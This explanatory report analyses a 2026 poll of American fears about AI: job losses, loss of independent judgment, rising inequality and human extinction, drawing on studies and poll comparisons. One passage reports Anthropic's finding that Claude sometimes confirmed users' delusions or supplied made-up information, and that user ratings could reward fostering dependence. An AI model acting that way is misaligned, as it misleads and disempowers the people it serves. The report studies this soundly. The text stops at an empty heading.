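Past automation has both reduced and increased employment in the occupations it affected. As farm machinery improved, Americans didn't eat enough extra food to keep everyone employed in farming, and its share of American workers fell from more than a third in 1900 to less than one in fifty today. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers grew slightly for about three decades, then fell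 as customers moved to online banking.

Jobs can also appear outside the occupation that AI changes. In the table's row for an elasticity of 0.5, 380 translators lose their jobs and about $3.04 million a month in pay. Customers keep about $1.94 million of that money because their total translation bill falls, AI suppliers receive $0.62 million, and $0.48 million covers the other costs of the extra documents. Whoever ends up with the money can spend it on restaurant meals, home repairs or anything else, and some of that spending pays other people's wages. How much of it reaches workers rather than company owners is a question about inequality.

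AI can also create new kinds of work, such as checking its output for errors or adapting it to a company's needs. Few respondents saw a big chance that it would, perhaps partly because nobody can reliably list such jobs in advance. A job that doesn't exist yet is much harder to picture than a chatbot replacing a customer service agent.

The hopeful cases depend on people still doing part of the work. In the example, AI saves half the translator's time, so doubling sales is enough to protect every job. If AI saved 95% of the time, sales would have to grow twentyfold. If it did everything, no increase in demand would bring the translators back, and any new jobs would have to come from work that AI couldn't also do more cheaply. This is the main reason to doubt that the history of farm machinery and cash machines is a good guide. Those machines did a narrow range of tasks, so displaced workers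 could move to other occupations, while AI is improving at many kinds of office work at once.

Even when total employment recovers, the people who lost their jobs may not get the new ones. A translator in her fifties can't easily become an electrician at a data center in another state. Layoffs can also come well before prices fall and new businesses open. Respondents who expected many jobs to disappear may have been thinking of the workers laid off and the period before the recovery, whatever they believed about total employment in the long run.

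### Signs of losses so far

The most visible evidence is companies' own announcements. In May 2026 the software company Intuit said it would lay off 17% of its employees worldwide to streamline its operations and focus on priorities that included AI. Such announcements are hard to interpret. A company may cut staff because AI now does their work, or to spend the money on developing AI products. It may also mention AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern. In June, Lange and Rozen noted that many of the announced cuts were at technology companies and that the US economy had posted strong job gains in recent months. They considered it unclear whether the job market as a whole would suffer.

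Reports from workers have a similar weakness, since people who lose a job often don't know why. Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, told Reuters that she had recently lost work writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI played a role. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios added that, according to research, the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller.

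A little arithmetic shows why a figure like 27% says so little about the number of jobs lost. Suppose AI had cost only one person in 200 a job, and each respondent knew 60 people well enough to hear about it. If the losses fell at random, the chance of knowing at least one such person would be:

1 − 0.995^60 = 0.26

If 0.5% of people had lost a job to AI, about a quarter of respondents could truthfully say they knew one of them, because dozens of friends and relatives can report the same layoff. Some of the 27% may also have blamed AI for a layoff that had another cause. Still, stories from friends probably influence opinion more than national statistics do.

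AI can also eliminate a job without anyone being laid off. A company may not replace an employee who leaves, or it may hire five graduates one year instead of ten. These losses don't appear in layoff figures, and the graduates who would have got the other five jobs never find out that AI was the reason. Young people are the most exposed because they are looking for their first job.

### Why employment studies can disagree

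Economists try to avoid these problems by looking at employment data, but the answer depends heavily on whose employment they examine. Some use payroll records to follow young workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. They compare these workers with older colleagues in the same occupations, or with young people in work that AI hardly affects. Others use government surveys of the whole workforce to check whether total employment, or the mix of occupations, is changing unusually fast.

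A serious loss of jobs in a small group can be almost invisible in the national figures. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 million of the country's 160 million workers are young people in highly exposed occupations, and that AI reduces their number by 10%. A payroll study of that group would show a sharp decline, but the country would have lost only 300,000 jobs, or about 0.2% of the total. The government's monthly household survey has a margin of error of several hundred thousand for changes in employment, so it could easily miss a loss of that size. Researchers could therefore be correct in reporting both a sharp decline within the group and no clear disruption nationally.

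The results also depend on which occupations a study compares. If employment in exposed occupations stays level while it grows by 10% elsewhere, the study will show a relative decline of about 9%, although no job has disappeared. It is harder to tell whether AI caused the difference, because interest rates rose steeply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes hit programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI. Comparing people within the same company partly solves this problem, since a company's financial troubles affect all its staff, but companies in trouble often stop hiring beginners first.

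Some researchers judge an occupation's exposure to AI by what the technology could do in principle, and others by what people actually use it for. These measures can differ widely because many workplaces have been slow to adopt AI. In Ipsos' June survey for Groundwork, 36% of employed Americans said they never used AI at work and another 23% said they rarely did, while only 17% used it every day. These figures suggest that much of AI's effect on employment, in either direction, had yet to happen when Ipsos asked Americans about the risk in October. They don't rule out job losses, since a company can replace people with AI that none of its remaining staff use.

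## People losing the ability to decide without AI

In the October poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk that people will become unable to decide things for themselves without AI, almost as many as feared that many jobs will be eliminated (65%). ABC News reported that majorities in every party held this view, as did 67% of adults under 50.

The item describes a kind of dependence. The words "ability" and "without AI" point to this reading, though some respondents may have been thinking of machines that make decisions without giving people a say. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer every message from a partner may find, after a few years, that writing one alone has become difficult, even though nobody took the decision away from them. When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant's judgment is unaffected, but they have no say in the outcome. A right to appeal to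 a human being would help the applicant but not the chatbot user.

The item is also about "people", so respondents may have been thinking of others rather than themselves. As with jobs, Americans tend to expect AI to be worse for the country than for themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one. Pew asked about effects of every kind, so these results are only a rough guide to what people expect AI to do to human judgment.

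Dependence would probably develop in steps. A person hands a task to AI, practices it less and loses some of the skill. They also check the AI's work less, because they trust it more or can no longer spot its mistakes. In the end they can't manage when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

### Handing over decisions

The largest study of the first step is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs or in which users left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked for romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged.

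The most common severe problem, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgments or decisions were even rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

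The study doesn't show whether anyone lost the ability to decide. Sharma and colleagues looked at single conversations, without following users over time, and mainly measured the potential for harm. They found signs, such as regret over a message Claude had drafted, that users had actually acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Claude itself rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one.

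Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to others. If those ratings reflect what people want, a company that trains its AI to please users may encourage them to hand over more of their decisions.

### Less practice and loss of skill

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at least once a week in office and other knowledge work, and collected 936 examples of how they used it. The workers described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing the AI, which implies less practice. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, which suggests less checking. Both findings rely on the workers' own accounts of their mental effort. The survey didn't test anyone's skill, and it can't show whether trust in AI reduces thinking or whether people trust AI with tasks that need little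 thought.

Measuring a loss of skill takes a comparison that few studies make. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence for such losses "nascent" and proposes a measure that, in simplified form, is:

skilling effect = unaided performance after a period with AI − unaided performance after the same period without AI

A negative result means using AI has made people worse at the task. The second term matters because people's performance changes anyway as they gain experience or their work gets harder.

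The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

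The study had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI, so other explanations remain possible. The patients also differed between the two periods, though one known difference makes the result more convincing. The later group included fewer women, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen. But Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they hurried through the procedures without AI, they may have found fewer adenomas because they had become less patient rather than less skilled.

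A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rates before and after AI were not significantly different.

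The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when they did others without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it entirely, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since their detection rate didn't rise while they used it. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian study wasn't randomized either.

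People can also fail to gain a skill in the first place. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which software developers learned to use unfamiliar programming tools with or without AI. Those with AI understood the tools less well afterward and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The trial had only 52 participants, according to Scientific American.

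An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students suggests that the design of the AI matters. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam without AI than students who had never had it. An AI tutor that made students work through the problems did not lower their scores.

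### Checking the AI less

Skill matters most when the AI makes a mistake. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer without much thought. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Faulty advice lowered accuracy even when participants had an incentive to be right, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept it. Some participants would probably have made the same mistakes unaided, so the 73.2% overstates how many errors the AI caused.

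Experts also defer to AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Skill evidently helps people catch an AI's mistakes, so losing it would make deferring to AI more dangerous. However, the researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in real use would have, and no patient's health was at stake.

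### Managing without AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest trial of what happens when people lose access to AI. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. Participants worked through a series of problems, and then the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

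| Experiment | Problems | People analyzed | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but participants with AI could get those answers from it. The rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers avoided this bias by testing everyone before giving anyone AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

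Health Nerd (2026), in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?*, raises another objection. Participants could skip problems, and a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In the third experiment the AI group skipped 8% of the final problems and the others skipped 1%, which Health Nerd considers the source of almost the whole effect. The published figures allow a check:

share correct among problems attempted = share solved / (1 − share skipped)

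This gives 0.76 / 0.92, or 83%, for the AI group and 0.89 / 0.99, or 90%, for the others. Skipping therefore explains a little less than half of the 13-point gap. In the second experiment, skipping explains about a third of the gap, and the remaining 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Health Nerd also suggests that people in the group without AI may have secretly used ChatGPT in another window throughout, while those who lost their assistant didn't bother to open one. This is harder to rule out than the first suggestion. Participants received a few dollars whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to try hard. Even if nobody cheated, the trial can't show a lasting loss of ability, because people used the AI for about 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards.

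How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores before they had access to it were similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Later performance depended more on how much reasoning people had kept doing themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

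A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Talking to a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points. When they judged new items alone right afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. But the accuracy they showed before using the chatbot fell by only 6.8 points over the same sessions, which may have been chance. This looks more like tiredness or a brief slump after using AI than a lasting loss. The study also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so harder news items in the later sessions may explain the decline.

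### The case for relying on AI

People have long let tools replace their skills, usually without regret. Few drivers who use satellite navigation mind that they can't navigate by the stars. If a tool is reliable and nearly always available, people can use the time they once spent practicing the skill for something else.

AI advice can also improve decisions, and the best evidence for this is stronger than any evidence of lost skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed tumors. The trial didn't measure deaths from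 breast cancer.

In colonoscopy, the gains and losses can be set against each other. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 21%. The fall in Poland was also about 21%. If both figures were right and applied to the same doctors, and s is the share of their procedures done with AI, then:

detection compared with never having AI = 1.21 × s + 0.79 × (1 − s)

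The result is 1 when s is one half. Doctors who used AI in most of their procedures would find more adenomas overall, even with weaker unaided skills, while those who had it only occasionally would find fewer. But Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that some doctors in the earlier trials were already doing worse without AI because they had become used to it, which would exaggerate its benefit. Zhou finds this hard to support without examining how each trial worked.

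People can also do worse by sticking to their own judgment. In another trial that Sánchez reviewed, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it would have done better by deferring to it more.

These arguments are most convincing when someone can eventually check the answer, such as whether a growth is an adenoma. They are weaker for decisions about how to live. A user can learn about divorce law from an AI, but whether to leave a marriage depends partly on what the user wants. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on them. By that standard, people who can't navigate by the stars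 aren't disempowered, but people who can't work out what they think of a friend probably are. There is little evidence on whether AI weakens this kind of judgment, which people would miss most, because it is much harder to test than skill with fractions, computer code or medical images.

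## Rising economic inequality

A narrower majority, 54% of Americans, saw a high risk that the growth of AI will increase economic inequality. ABC News reported similar majorities at every income level, but Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk. The poll doesn't show that people on low incomes are distinctly more worried, although they might seem to have the most to fear from a wider gap. The majorities that ABC News described as similar could still differ modestly. If each income group made up a quarter of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 6 points between two of them.

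### Who expects to gain from AI

The question was about the economy, not the respondent's own income, so a well-paid respondent could see a high risk of rising inequality and still expect to benefit. Semafor reported that in the Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, about 40% of people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning less than $50,000. According to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 viewed AI favorably in April 2026. High and low earners may therefore agree that the gap will widen because high earners expect to gain from AI and low earners expect to lose out.

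High earners also have reasons to worry, since AI is improving quickly at the office work many of them do. They probably know the technology better. Lange and Rozen reported that 50% of college graduates use AI regularly, compared with 34% of people without degrees.

Party loyalties could hide an effect of income. If the share of Democrats were 10 points higher among high earners than among low earners, and the share of Republicans 10 points lower, the 30-point party gap would make high earners about 3 points more likely to see a high risk. That could cancel out a small income effect in the other direction. Comparing high and low earners within each party would test this.

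Distrust of the economy may matter more than income. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, concluded that voters see AI arriving in an economy already rigged for the elite. That is the firm's interpretation, not a percentage that can be compared with the 54%. In its polling, 79% worried that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries. Gizmodo reported the firm's results under the headline *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

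### How AI could widen or narrow the gaps

AI can change the pay gaps between workers by changing what their skills are worth. When software can do a task, employers pay less to people whose main skill is doing it. Workers who can use the software's output, for instance by turning its drafts into advice for a client, may produce and earn more. Inequality rises if the workers whose pay falls were already poorly paid. If AI took over much of programmers' work but little of plumbers' work, it could narrow the pay gap between them, because programmers usually earn more.

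Industrial robots are an earlier case with better evidence of cause and effect. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarizes research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who compared local labor markets in the United States. They found that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Those robots mostly did factory work, so AI may affect different people.

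The other gap is between people who live mainly on pay and people who own companies, shares or property. If a company replaces employees with AI, some of the money it spent on wages goes to the AI supplier, and some may become profit. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) points out that households own capital much more unevenly than they earn wages, so a shift of income toward capital can widen inequality.

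The size of that shift depends partly on competition. If many companies sell equally good AI, they have to keep prices low, and the businesses that use it will compete to pass the savings on to customers. If a few companies dominate, their owners can keep more of the gains. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described both possibilities in a November speech covered in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), and said that nobody knows how widely people will share the benefits.

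AI could also narrow pay gaps, since several workplace studies have found that it helps weaker performers most. A beginner with a good AI assistant can do work that once required years of experience, and if pay follows output, the beginner's pay moves closer to the expert's. Barr suggested that cheap AI could give small businesses skills and information they lack.

Beginners can catch up with experts this way only if they get the job, and Barr saw signs that AI was already replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. The gap could also close because experts' pay falls. Workers would then be more equal, but company owners would move further ahead of them.

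### How everyone can gain while inequality grows

Inequality can increase even if AI makes nobody poorer. Labor's share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Suppose AI raises output by 10% after inflation, while labor's share falls from 52% to 49%. The growth in total pay is then:

growth in pay = (1 + growth in output) × new labor share / old labor share − 1

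This gives 1.10 × 49 / 52 − 1, or about 3.7%. Capital income, which is everything that doesn't go to labor, grows much faster:

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Total pay | 52 | 53.9 | +3.7% |
| Capital income | 48 | 56.1 | +16.9% |

Of the 10 additional units of output, workers receive 1.9 and owners 8.1. Total pay rises only because output grows enough to make up for labor's smaller share. If labor's share fell by the same amount but output grew by less than about 6.1% (52 / 49 − 1), workers would receive less than before.

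Many people receive both pay and capital income, so the effect on households is smaller than the table might suggest. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 30% of all pay and 70% of all capital income. Their total income would grow by 12.7% and everyone else's by 7.4%. The richest tenth's share of the country's income would rise from 49.2% to 50.4%, or 1.2 points, compared with the 3-point fall in labor's share. If ordinary workers owned more stock, through pension funds for example, the increase would be smaller.

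*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI can raise wages while reducing labor's share of income. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch between workers and AI when their relative costs change. If the elasticity is above 1, more AI reduces labor's share, but wages still rise unless the elasticity passes a second, higher threshold. Under the model's standard assumptions, a 10% expansion of AI raises wages but lowers labor's share by about 1%, from 53% to roughly 52.5%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of AI's effects.

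### Labor's share so far

Labor's share of income has fallen in the United States, though most of the fall came before the current AI boom. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services in the country, according to Commerce Department data reported in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The annual figures below come from the official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

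| Period | Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2021 | 53.0% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2023 | 51.5% |
| 2024 | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 50.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |

If less than half of income goes to workers in 2026, it will be the first full year below half since 1929, when the official series begins and the share was 49.5%. International Business Times described 2026 as on track to be the first such year on record, which the series doesn't quite support. The picture could change, because the government often revises its estimates. In December 2025 the Bureau of Economic Analysis put the share for 2024 at 51.9%, half a point above its current figure. An upward revision of that size would lift the latest quarter back above 50%.

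The share of income going to workers has fallen because profits have grown faster than pay, which can happen even while pay rises. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows that corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $384 billion in the second.

News reports often cite another measure, which covers businesses outside farming and counts part of self-employed people's income as pay. In *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that this measure was at its lowest since the series began in 1947. The 52.8% figure is higher than 49.6% because of what it includes, so comparing the two would give a false impression of a sudden drop.

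### How much of the decline comes from AI

Economists have no agreed estimate of AI's contribution, but the timing puts a rough limit on it. Employees' share of gross domestic income fell by 6.7 percentage points between 1970 and 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and by another 2.1 points between 2022 and the third quarter of 2026. If AI caused all of the later fall, it would account for about a quarter of the decline since 1970. Its true contribution is probably smaller, since the forces that had reduced the share for decades didn't stop in 2022.

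Some of the decline comes from the way the government counts income, rather than from a transfer from workers to owners. *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported an analysis by the Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala of the business-sector measure, which has fallen by about 7.5 points since the 1990s. Duggirala attributed 40% of this, or 3 points, to how income is counted. For example, some business owners changed their companies' legal form for tax reasons, which turned their wages into profits on paper. The other 4.5 points came mostly from higher markups (the amount companies charge above their costs), automation and workers' weaker bargaining power.

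One of the measurement problems Duggirala raises applies to AI in particular. The government calculates labor's share by dividing pay by output, without first subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. Computers lose value quickly, so an economy with more of them must spend more of its income replacing them. A data center boom can therefore reduce labor's measured share without making the data centers' owners any richer.

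Garga and Olivei compared industries in the years since the pandemic and found that technological change, which includes ordinary software and machinery as well as AI, explains part of the decline. They found less evidence that companies' market power had separately increased. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, believes the productivity gains behind the falling share largely came before the AI boom. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported that Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, found that returns on capital had moved to a higher level after the pandemic. If the change began with the pandemic, it started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

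Other economists give AI a larger role. In Scheid's *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (2026), Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union argued that heavy spending on AI tilts the economy toward capital, with the returns going largely to shareholders. James Knightley of the bank ING said AI had allowed many companies to delay or reduce hiring. Both explanations are plausible, but if AI were the main cause, the fall in labor's share should be concentrated in the industries that use AI most. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead found that labor's share was falling within industries generally, much as it had after earlier recessions.

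Labor's share can fall even if employment doesn't. In the worked example above, it falls by 3 points without anyone losing a job. This weakens the argument by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, that a large fall is unlikely because most workers who lose their jobs to AI will move to new ones.

### Research on AI and pay gaps

Comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times would provide stronger evidence. If labor's share or the pay gap changed at each company only after it adopted AI, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Most recent research concerns hiring and unemployment rather than pay, and its results conflict. According to a review by Brookings, a think tank, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline started before ChatGPT came out, and they think rising interest rates fit the timing better.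 Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found that unemployment had risen less among workers more exposed to AI.

AI is likely to affect hiring before pay, because employers rarely cut current employees' wages. Its effects on pay are also easy to misread. Suppose an occupation has five beginners earning $40,000 each and five experts earning $100,000 each, and three of the beginners lose their jobs to AI. Average pay among those still employed rises from $70,000 to about $83,000, although nobody has received a raise. A study that leaves out the three beginners would miss the main way AI had increased inequality.

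## Human extinction

A third of Americans (33%) saw a high risk that the growth of AI will lead to human extinction. This was the lowest share for any of the five harms. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk.

Still, 33% is a large share for such an extreme outcome. The United States has about 270 million adults, so it represents nearly 90 million people. Extinction would also be permanent, while people can repair at least some of the damage from the other four harms. For example, a bank can restore hacked accounts, and a laid-off worker may find another job.

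The result doesn't show that a third of Americans expect AI to kill everyone, since even a small chance of so great a loss can seem like a high risk. A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale:

expected deaths = probability of extinction × world population

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction equals 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many people as died in World War II. A respondent who judges risk by expected deaths could choose "high risk" while being 99% sure that humanity will survive AI.

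Other respondents may have answered without much thought. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 25% said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. "Somewhat likely" is a milder answer than "high risk", so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a fair number of people seem to give worried answers about extinction whatever cause they are asked about.

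### How the wording changes the result

Several pollsters asked about similar dangers in September 2026. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Public First, in a poll for Politico, asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a broader worry, that AI models will act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026, but only for liberals and conservatives. A few months earlier, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters.

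Older surveys worded the question in other ways. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 about threats to civilization. The research organization Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50. MarketingProfs reported a YouGov survey from late 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked what would happen if companies developed such AI without proper safeguards.

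| Poll | Date | What respondents judged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Future AI potentially threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First, in Anadolu Agency | September 2026 | Advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Reuters | May 2023 | AI threatening civilization | 61% believe it could |
| CBS News | September 2026 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
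| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Advanced AI significantly harming humanity if it lacks safeguards | About 50% very likely |
| YouGov | 2026 | AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI causing the end of the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | November–December 2024 | AI causing the end of the human race | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
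| ABC News | October 2026 | Human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
| Jain | May–June 2026 | Humanity going extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI causing extinction within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | AI causing extinction within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |

The three national figures from September and October 2026 range from 33% to 73%, but much of that gap comes from how many answers each figure includes. In the Public First poll, 17% of adults said it was "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned. If only the top two Public First answers and Quinnipiac's "very concerned" are counted, the three figures are 33%, 37% and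 38%. Treating "significant" and "very concerned" as equivalent to "high risk" is a judgment, but the polls probably disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

Answers also depend on which event the question describes. A threat to human survival doesn't always end in extinction, so someone who trusts governments to stop a dangerous AI could still agree that it might threaten humanity. Civilization could also collapse without everyone dying. The Future of Life Institute's question was about AI without safeguards, so someone who fully expects companies to install good safeguards could still answer that harm would be very likely.

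Pollsters often ask about concern rather than likelihood. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" can refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel about it. YouGov's 2023 poll asked about both concern and likelihood, and the results for AI were almost the same, with 46% concerned and 44% thinking extinction at least somewhat likely. People didn't simply give the same answer to both questions, since 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about one. For AI, whether a poll asks about concern or likelihood probably explains little of the spread in results.

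Time limits seem to matter more. When Rethink Priorities extended the period from 10 years to 50, the share who saw extinction as at least moderately likely rose from 9% to 22%. YouGov's 44% came from a question asked the same month with no time limit. The two pollsters also used different answer scales and different groups of volunteers, so the time limit can't explain the whole difference.

People can give different answers about different periods without changing their minds. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in any given year. The chance of it happening within n years is then:

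chance within n years = 1 − 0.99^n

That works out to about 10% within 10 years, 39% within 50 and 63% within 100. The same person could reasonably call extinction unlikely in the next decade and likely in the next century. ABC's paraphrase of the October item gave no time frame, so a "high risk" answer could refer to either period.

Naming a cause may also raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes in 2023, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same interview, 46% were concerned about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone who fears extinction from one cause should also fear extinction in general, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the other two. A specific danger is probably easier to imagine than extinction in general.

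The questions YouGov asked beforehand mattered less than its critics had expected. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. Its second poll asked about extinction before mentioning those risks and added questions about other possible causes of extinction. The share concerned about AI was 46% in both polls.

### How much people think about it

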